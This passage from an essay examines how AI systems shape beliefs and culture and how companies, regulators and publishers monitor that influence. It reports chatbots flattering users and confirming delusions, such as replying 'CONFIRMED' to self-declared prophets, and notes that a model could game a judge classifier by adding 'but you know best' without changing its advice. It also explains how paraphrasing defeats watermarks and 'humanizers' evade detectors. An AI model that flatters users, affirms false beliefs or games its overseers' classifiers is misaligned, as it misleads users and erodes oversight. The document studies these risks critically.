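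Kulveit is concerned with how harmful a lasting idea can be. He makes the argument briefly in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* and at greater length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper he wrote with colleagues. The paper claims that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. If AI systems replaced people in those roles, people could gradually lose influence over all three. As 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains, this could happen even if nobody ever built an AI that sought power. The argument about culture runs as follows:

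1. Ideas vary, and some spread better than others.
2. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on.
3. An idea that destroyed the people who held it therefore tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be.
4. AI systems can increasingly produce ideas, select them and pass them on, including to one another.
5. An idea that spreads mainly between AI systems doesn't depend on the welfare of the people it affects.
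6. The limit therefore weakens, and ideas could last that are far worse for people than any that lasted before.

The Xhosa cattle-killing prophecy is Kulveit's example of the third step, and he compares it to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread well. If a virus lives mainly in one species, this limit doesn't protect another species that it infects only occasionally. It never gave much protection against harmful ideas either, since an ideology can survive by harming groups other than its believers.

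The essay's example of the fourth step is a recipe. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. The paper's example is Bing's Sydney persona. Users posted so many of its conversations that the persona became part of later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting can bring out something similar in other companies' models.

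The paper adds that societies slowly learned to resist spam, but AI could produce and test ideas faster than societies learn to resist them. Kulveit expects ideas that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them, as some Spiralists did on a small scale. He thinks this is more likely than mass self-destruction.

One reader of the essay replied that its argument also leads to a false conclusion. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to spread, so by the same reasoning they should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with the survival of the Xhosa, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another reader answered that ideas that don't depend on a group have no tendency to destroy it and may have no effect on it. This reader also pointed out that the prophecy did depend on the Xhosa, who were most of its potential believers.

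The reply would defeat a claim that ideas carried by AI will evolve to destroy people, but Kulveit claims only that very harmful ideas could last. This also limits what we can predict from his argument, since removing a safeguard makes a disaster possible, but something else has to make it likely. Colonial history suggests that this limit isn't very reassuring, because the ideas that justified taking Xhosa land spread among people who didn't suffer from them.

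The third step is also less secure than it looks. The prophecy failed publicly, and many survivors may have stopped believing it for that reason. If failed predictions end harmful beliefs, part of the safeguard would remain, at least for ideas people can test.

The fifth step describes a possible future. In 2026, people still own, pay for and choose the models, and companies usually adjust them to prevent personas like Sydney. An idea that makes a chatbot plainly bad for its users is therefore still at a disadvantage. Kulveit answers that money and votes don't protect people whose preferences have changed: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

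Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who notice the danger and resist. This is slightly unfair, because the paper does discuss how societies build up resistance and steer culture through education and criticism. But its suggestion that AI would outpace this resistance is a conjecture. Speakers began to drop the word "delve" within two years of ChatGPT's release, perhaps partly because they had learned where it came from, though a belief that has become part of someone's identity would be much harder to drop.

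### Earlier media and the danger of protecting people

Earlier media also changed how people spoke and what they believed. Printing helped to standardise spelling and carried Martin Luther's pamphlets across Germany. Television gave millions of people the same catchphrases, and social media platforms already used software to choose what people read. Some fears about these changes look exaggerated. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Michael Phillips reviewed the evidence in 1997 and argued that some advertising was manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimated its power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

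*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that earlier technologies affected culture enormously, but argues that people were always needed to produce and spread it. This difference is central to Kulveit's argument. It matters less for the argument about diversity, since a national broadcaster could also send the same message to everyone. Societies' adaptation to earlier technologies also doesn't show that the changes were harmless. The paper mentions the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping both public attitudes and government policy.

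Attempts to protect people from ideas have also caused harm. In 1616 the Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book, which placed the Sun rather than the Earth at the centre, and the book stayed on its list of forbidden works until 1835. An official who could tell chatbots which ideas to avoid might have more influence than those censors, because one instruction could apply to millions of conversations at once. Kulveit and his colleagues warn that a state which controls culture to protect people from AI gains power over how its citizens understand the world, which makes the state harder to hold to account.

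Truth is the easiest test to abuse, because whoever applies it has to decide what is true. A regulator can object to hidden instructions, flattery or requests to recruit other users without ruling on the idea they promote. When the decision depends on truth, as with dangerous medical advice, the regulator should publish its evidence and let people challenge it. Any restriction should apply to what the model does, so people remain free to argue for the idea themselves.

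## Monitoring and limiting influence at the company that runs the model

When a chatbot flatters users or asks them to recruit other people, it mostly does so in private conversations, which outsiders see only if users publish them. The company that runs the model can examine these conversations on a large scale and change the model, so it is in the best position to catch harmful influence early. But the company also makes money from these conversations, and they may contain things users have told no one else.

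### Reviewing conversations without reading them

People send chatbots far more messages than a company's staff could read, so companies use language models to review them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this.

A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary. Staff see the groups, their sizes and any scores, such as an average rating from 1 to 5 for how worrying the conversations seem. To protect privacy, the system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that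 still includes private information.

The researchers tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Reviewing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. In another, many accounts were using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. A company could use the same method to look for users pasting in seed prompts like those the Spiralists shared, or for conversations in which the model asks the user to publish something. It would probably miss the first few cases, because it only finds behaviour that recurs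 across many conversations.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who study general patterns have no access to the conversations themselves. Safety investigations are an exception. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these investigations omit the minimum group size and the final privacy check, that staff can trace the results to individual accounts, and that a few authorised employees may read conversations the system has flagged.

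In spring 2026, three outside research groups used the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, to answer their own questions. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains that a badly worded question can cause the system to put conversations in misleading categories, a mistake that is hard to notice when researchers can't read the conversations. This weakness affects every percentage the system produces. Some questions worked well on a public collection of chats but failed on Claude's.

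### Anthropic's study of users' judgement

The largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for conversations that might weaken people's own judgement. It used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in three categories:

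| Category | Example of a severe case | Severe cases, share of conversations | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The model confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the model to decide what is right | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

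The last column is probably an underestimate, because it counts only people who gave some sign within the same conversation, such as regret over a message Claude had written for them.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

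Claude distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with the user, and rarely by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users claimed to be prophets or divine beings and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", much as the chatbots did in Spiralism. Some people who had adopted false beliefs were preparing public announcements, which would spread those beliefs further if anyone believed them.

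The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They couldn't establish why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The mix of people giving ratings may also have shifted. For example, if a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations.

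More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the ratings people gave. This is a lenient test, because a conversation that people rated moderate and the model rated severe still counts as agreement. The study also covers only one company's users, and the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief that develops over several weeks. Severe cases are far from typical, however. In the 2026 pilot, a group at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

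### OpenAI's figures and its safety summaries

OpenAI counts users instead of conversations. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares would be about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, and some people would be in more than one group.

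These estimates are not comparable with Anthropic's, since one user can have many conversations in a week. They also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on users. A person in a manic episode counts towards the 0.07% whether ChatGPT encouraged her delusion, questioned it or had nothing to do with it.

A warning sign may appear long before the request that makes it matter, or in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company changed ChatGPT in May 2026 to account for this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of danger in the same conversation. A separate model also writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

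In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of responses or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but an error could still carry over into later conversations.

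The change covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Someone whose belief in a secret mission grows over 30 conversations would get no safety summary unless she also seemed likely to hurt herself or somebody else.

### Why most alarms can be false

When harm is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. As an illustration, suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains harmful influence, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. The general formula is:

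share of alarms that are correct = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s is the share of harmful ones that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Lowering f to 0.01% would make nearly half of the alarms correct. Using the detector where harm is more common would also help. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, about 90% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

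OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimates, comparing them to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A large chatbot would also generate too many false alarms for any team to review. With 100 million conversations a day, the detector in the example would raise about 9,000 true alarms and 100,000 false ones.

The mistakes would affect some groups of users more than others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations, had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A detector for delusional beliefs would probably flag novelists, members of small religions and people worried about a relative's delusions.

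A company should therefore not ban an account or alert anyone's family because of a single alarm, which in the example would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Anthropic's policy in 2024 was to take no automatic enforcement action based only on Clio's groups. An automatic response makes more sense if it does little harm when it is wrong, such as having the chatbot answer more carefully or having a different model take over the conversation. A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since two equally good detectors would then both flag 81 harmful conversations and about one harmless one. In practice, two detectors built on similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

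False alarms also make it hard to measure rare harms. The detector in the example would raise the same 1,090 alarms if no conversation were harmful and it wrongly flagged 0.109% of them. A small change in the detector could therefore look like a large change in users. Anthropic's rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be errors, and 95% agreement with human raters to within one level doesn't rule that out. Before a company announces that a harm is rising or falling, it should have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with the users' permission.

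### Flattery and opinions

Training against flattery has the most direct evidence behind it. Anthropic searched a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 for requests for personal guidance. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The company reported flattery in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026).

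Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained with new data on guidance, flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and less often on other subjects too. Two versions of a model usually differ in many ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement. The figures come from Anthropic's own classifier and don't measure whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

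A model can also learn to satisfy a classifier without changing its advice. Sharma and colleagues used a model to judge whether a chatbot's answers took decisions away from users. This judge sometimes rated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them.

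Companies also write rules about when a model should give its opinions or affirm a user's beliefs. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues by default, partly because it talks to so many people. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells ChatGPT to respect users' relationships with other people and to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress.

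There is little evidence that a rule against volunteering opinions prevents influence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models instructed not to recommend anything still shifted people's values for a few minutes. Such a rule also does nothing when users ask for an opinion. In Sharma and colleagues' study, nearly everyone whose value judgements were at risk had asked Claude for a verdict, often by asking questions such as "am I wrong?"

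### Breaks, resets and memory

In 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it didn't report in its announcement whether people take the breaks or whether the breaks help. They might help when a conversation risks distorting someone's beliefs about reality, because in Anthropic's data that risk usually grew as the conversation went on. The risk to value judgements or actions usually stayed about the same, so a break might help less there.

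A reset goes further by starting a new conversation without the earlier messages, so the model can't build on them. But the user still remembers them and can start again. Some people in Anthropic's study kept "memory files" to restore a chatbot's romantic persona in each new session. Lu and colleagues also found that drift depends mainly on the user's latest message, which suggests that the benefit would be brief if the user returned to the same subject. A company could measure the effect by resetting some long conversations at random points, with users' consent, and asking users with and without resets about their beliefs a week later.

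Memory of past conversations can let a chatbot keep a persona and a shared belief going for months, but removing that memory also prevents it from detecting a danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, because they store warning signs separately from the memory that personalises answers. Nobody has published a test of whether less memory leads to fewer false beliefs.

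### Tests before release

A company can test a model for harmful influence before releasing it. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version, according to an automated grader. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%.

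These scores don't describe ordinary use because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The older version was therefore bound to score poorly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o reported a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about which responses were desirable, so it isn't clear what a score above 90% means.

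OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that the company has since developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where the more dangerous behaviour may appear only after many messages. But a company can't learn from simulated users whether real ones would be persuaded. That requires experiments with people, such as those Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind.

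### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies have disagreed about whether these frameworks should include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, listed it as one of four main risks, and the company promised not to release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safety measures. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

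In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address the risk through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and gradual changes in belief rarely fit that description.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a threshold that triggers further safety measures. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so it is unclear whether the shift of about 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would count. In its October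 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but set no threshold because it thought the ability was too poorly understood.

The advantage of Google DeepMind's approach is that the company has to test for manipulation and decide in advance what result would worry it. But its threshold and OpenAI's ban on campaigning mainly address deliberate misuse. Nobody needed to misuse GPT-4o for Spiralism to spread, and no single conversation did severe harm on a large scale. In cases like that, ordinary product decisions, such as how much flattery to allow, may therefore matter more than anything in a safety framework.

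### Privacy and commercial interest

The strongest reason to distrust company monitoring is that it requires a company to analyse its users' most private conversations. Anthropic hired a team from Imperial College London to audit the data it shared with outside researchers, and the team could not identify any users. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and concluded that protections like Clio's are not sufficient.

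Monitoring for influence on beliefs also creates a danger, because a record of which users hold strange political or religious views would be valuable to a hostile government. A company can reduce this risk by scoring the model's messages instead of the user's opinions. For example, it can count how often its chatbot asks users to recruit others, without recording what those users believe.

The company's commercial interests may also conflict with its users' interests. In Anthropic's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People can't complain about a false belief they haven't noticed, so a company that trains on ratings may reward the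 model for instilling false beliefs.

The effect on training seems weaker than that suggests. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers that scored best with a program of the kind Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic had trained this program to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. Ordinary training may not make the problem worse, but a company that wants to reduce it has to aim for that specifically.

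Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did with its study, but they still choose what to measure and when to publish. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked, but Anthropic had selected the three groups and controlled the data. Lawsuits also put pressure on companies, and a California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

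### Models that nobody monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then sees none of the conversations and can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Lopez brought out Spiralist behaviour in one of these models, the small Gemma 3 4B. A propagandist, or a user who dislikes the restrictions on a commercial chatbot, can switch to such a model.

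Monitoring is still useful despite this limit. Influence on a whole population depends on how many people use a model, and a company's model with hundreds of millions of users can do more accidental damage than one on a few thousand private computers. Training against flattery also stays in a model after someone downloads it, unless they retrain it. Businesses that offer open-weight models as an online service could monitor them too. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, which other companies could apply to their own users' conversations.

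### Filters that steer belief

Another possible defence is to give each person an AI that screens their incoming messages and warns about manipulative ones or blocks them. This could help even against a model that nobody monitors, but the filter would need to distinguish manipulation from honest attempts to change someone's mind.

A filter that screens messages for manipulation might work by predicting what the sender would normally write and flagging anything unusual. Suppose that Anna has decided, after months of reading, that eating meat is wrong, and she wants to tell her friend Ben. Her AI warns her that the message is out of character and that Ben's filter may block her, so she drops the subject. The filters' predictions have determined which moral arguments Ben hears, even though nobody has manipulated either of them. If filters like this were everywhere, people's beliefs could change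 only in directions that the filters predicted. Mistakes in the filters would also be hard to correct, because the filters might flag a proposal to change them as manipulation.

A better filter would consider a message's likely effect on Ben and ignore whether it was typical of Anna. Anyone who designs a message to mislead him has to predict how he will react, and an equally capable filter could make the same prediction. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts several natural-sounding messages each time and always sends the one that will move Ben furthest towards some belief. The filter could tell little from one such message, but if half of ordinary messages would move him that way, ten in a row would do so by chance only about once in a thousand times.

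But ten messages in a row might also point the same way because the belief is true and the sender has good reasons for it. The filter can check the evidence for a claim about a medicine, but on a moral question with no agreed answer, it can't tell a good argument from skilful manipulation without relying on its own view of the right conclusion. If it blocks messages on that basis, it is steering Ben itself. The filter also has to be about as capable as the attacker's AI, which would be expensive if attackers used the best models available.

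This objection is strong against filters that block messages silently, but weaker against filters that show Ben the message with a factual correction, or tell him that the last ten messages all pushed him the same way. In those cases he can still judge the argument himself. Even such a filter would influence him by pointing out some things and not others, so he should be able to see its rules and turn it off. The companies face the same problem, because a classifier that looks for delusions applies somebody's idea of which beliefs are delusional.

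## Norms for publishing and reusing AI-written text

When a user pastes a chatbot's answer into an encyclopedia article or a forum post, the company behind the chatbot loses control of the text. It then reaches people who never opened the chatbot, and it may end up in the training data of later models. Publishers and forums can refuse such text or tell readers where it came from, and companies that train models can leave it out. But they first have to recognise it, and writers rarely disclose that they used a chatbot.

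### Disclosure rules

English Wikipedia, the scientific publisher Springer Nature and the forum LessWrong all tightened their rules in 2026. Wikipedia's volunteer editors went furthest, banning AI-generated content from new and existing articles in March, whereas their previous guideline had covered only articles written from scratch (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

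*Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing language is green, drafting an explanatory summary is amber, and presenting a model's hypothesis as a person's own is red, meaning it is forbidden. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to put an AI Use Declaration at the end of each paper. The declaration should now mention AI copy editing, which the publisher used to exempt.

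LessWrong lets authors post AI-written text if they put it in a visibly different block that names the model. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains that this rule applies to human writing that a model has substantially edited, but not to writing with only light edits. The forum also runs posts through a detector and automatically rejects those that score too high, even if the author is an established member.

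| Use of AI | English Wikipedia | Springer Nature | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the author's own text | Allowed after review | Allowed, and authors should declare it | Light edits need no label |
| Writing whole passages | Banned, with an exception for translation | Some drafting allowed, with human checks and disclosure | Allowed inside a labelled block |
| Supplying ideas that the author puts into her own words | Claims need a published source, as always | Authors must disclose it | No label needed |

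The last row matters most for the spread of ideas, and the rules differ most there. LessWrong's moderators mainly want to protect what they call testimony. They don't want a reader to ask an author why she is so confident of a claim and find that a model wrote the sentence and she doesn't really believe it. An author can still take an argument from a chatbot, believe it and restate it, so the rule lets ideas pass from AI to people unmarked.

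A forum could instead ask authors to estimate how much of a post an AI wrote, for example more than 10% or more than 30%. One LessWrong author, who dictates his drafts and has Gemini tidy them, suggested this. A moderator replied that knowing a post is half AI-written doesn't help, because readers still can't tell which statements reflect the author's own experience. The author also worried that the new rule would force him to label several of his popular posts as AI output. Moderators told him the posts were fine, partly because they had scored zero on the detector, so the line between light and heavy editing depends partly on a detector's score.

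Authors seldom comply with disclosure rules that nobody enforces. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals, 70% of which had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. Use of AI writing tools grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without. Of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use. If models had helped with 13.5% of them, the minimum estimate for medical abstracts in 2024, about 10,000 should have disclosed it. Some authors who disclosed nothing broke no rule, since policies like Springer Nature's old one exempted copy editing, but such exemptions can hardly explain a gap this large.

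The preprint server arXiv punishes carelessness instead. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, according to 404 Media. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the chatbot to its user. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The ban also doesn't cover ideas that came from a model if the authors checked the paper carefully. But it is hard to accuse someone wrongly on this kind of evidence, which makes unchecked text a good place to start enforcing norms. The charity Wiki Education takes a similar approach with the new Wikipedia editors it trains. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia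 editing* describes spot-checking their work mainly to make sure that the citations are real.

### What a label does to readers

A label might make people less likely to adopt an AI's ideas, if they discount arguments they know a machine wrote. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A random third saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, another third saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

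Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. About 95% of those who saw the AI label accepted that an AI was the author, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring or disbelieving the label. The labels also had no significant effect on whether people thought the message accurate or intended to share it, so there is no sign that labels slow its spread.

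The experiment had no control group that received no message, so the messages may not account for all of the 9.74 points, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels. The choice of label matters more, because "expert AI model" is flattering and a plain "AI-generated" might have made people more sceptical. The researchers also chose little-known policies, on which people's opinions are easy to change. Among older participants, the message moved opinions about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

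Other studies have found that AI labels lower people's ratings of a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and another in which people liked vaccine messages less if they believed an AI had written them. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so the change in opinion, which Gallegos and colleagues measured, is the better guide to whether people adopt an idea. Explicit warnings may do no better than labels. Rahman and colleagues cite research which found that warning people about biased writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence.

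Labels are still useful for other purposes. They let readers skip AI text, which reduces exposure, and they let companies that train models find it without a detector. They also help researchers who study how people write, because a labelled paragraph isn't evidence that its author has adopted the model's vocabulary. These uses require authors to apply labels honestly and readers to notice them. One LessWrong moderator, seeing the forum's new block for the first time, thought that only its first paragraph was by an AI. If hardly anyone discloses AI use, readers also can't conclude that unlabelled text was written by a person.

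### Watermarks

A company can make its model's text identifiable without relying on authors by adding a statistical watermark, a slight, deliberate bias in the model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a program can detect. In the best-known method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two lists before the model chooses each new word. It then makes the words on one list slightly more likely to be chosen.

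Suppose the model has written "the results were" and could continue with either "clear" or "plain". If the key puts "clear" on the favoured list after the word "were", the model becomes somewhat more likely to write "clear". After a different word, "clear" may not be on the list, so the watermark doesn't make the model overuse any particular word.

Someone who has the key can count the favoured words. If each list contains half of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing of the key will use favoured words about half the time. The test compares the actual count, g, with the count expected in a text of T words:

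z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A 200-word text should contain about 100 favoured words. If it contains 140, z is about 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 100 million texts. Short texts are much harder to judge. In a 20-word post, the same proportion would be 14 favoured words, and a count that high occurs by chance about 6% of the time.

Paraphrasing removes the watermark because each list of favoured words depends on the word before. Suppose someone rewrites the 200-word text and only 50 of its words still follow the same word as before. About 35 of those will be favoured, along with about 75 of the other 150, for a total of 110. About one in eleven ordinary human texts of that length would reach the same count. When a person tells a friend what she learned from the chatbot, practically none of the original word pairs survive, so only about half the words will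 be favoured. A watermark can therefore identify copied text, but it can't track an idea that people pass on in their own words.

Watermarking makes little difference to readers. In a trial of a related method on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, users rated marked and unmarked answers as equally good. But people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch the watermark off. Publishers also can't check for it unless the AI company shares its key or offers a checking service, and they would need such a service from every company.

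Even without a watermark, text often reveals which company's model wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed stories and articles by 34 models to other models and asked which one had written each. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the models did much worse on texts from the other eight developers, getting at most 35% right. The models usually mistook text by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Claude's.

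### How often detectors are wrong

Publishers that can't rely on disclosure or watermarks use detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on older writing. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the texts, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, but other teams have found similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false alarms from Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 1.5%.

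How often a publisher wrongly flags human writing also depends on which detector labels it counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were very rare when only the label "AI" counted, but considerably more common, especially with Pangram, when "mixed" counted too.

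The detectors' error rates on recent writing are much less certain. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran 642 published abstracts through the same two detectors. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Desai and colleagues found that leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of new news articles that Pangram had judged human. Some of these writers surely had AI help, so the figures are not error rates. The true error rate on today's writing could be close to the old one or hundreds of times higher, and a publisher needs to know which. Among 100,000 human-written articles, a rate of 0.01% would mean ten false accusations, while 5% would mean 5,000.

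Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 118 of them differently, including 108 that Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Requiring both detectors to agree before treating an article as AI-written would reduce false accusations but let more AI text through.

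### Who gets accused

A publisher that relies on detector scores alone will mostly catch people who use AI modestly and aren't trying to hide it. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract without seeing the rest of the paper. Pangram then flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the earlier period and 80% of those from the later one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Many universities and journals allow this kind of help, and researchers writing in a second language have particular reason to use it. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, the detectors caught no more than 4%.

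The risk also varies by subject. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. Texts with many long words and a lot of academic vocabulary scored higher, but a traditional academic style isn't enough to trigger a flag, since Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013–15. Either theologians now use AI much more than chemists do, or they have started to write more like AI does.

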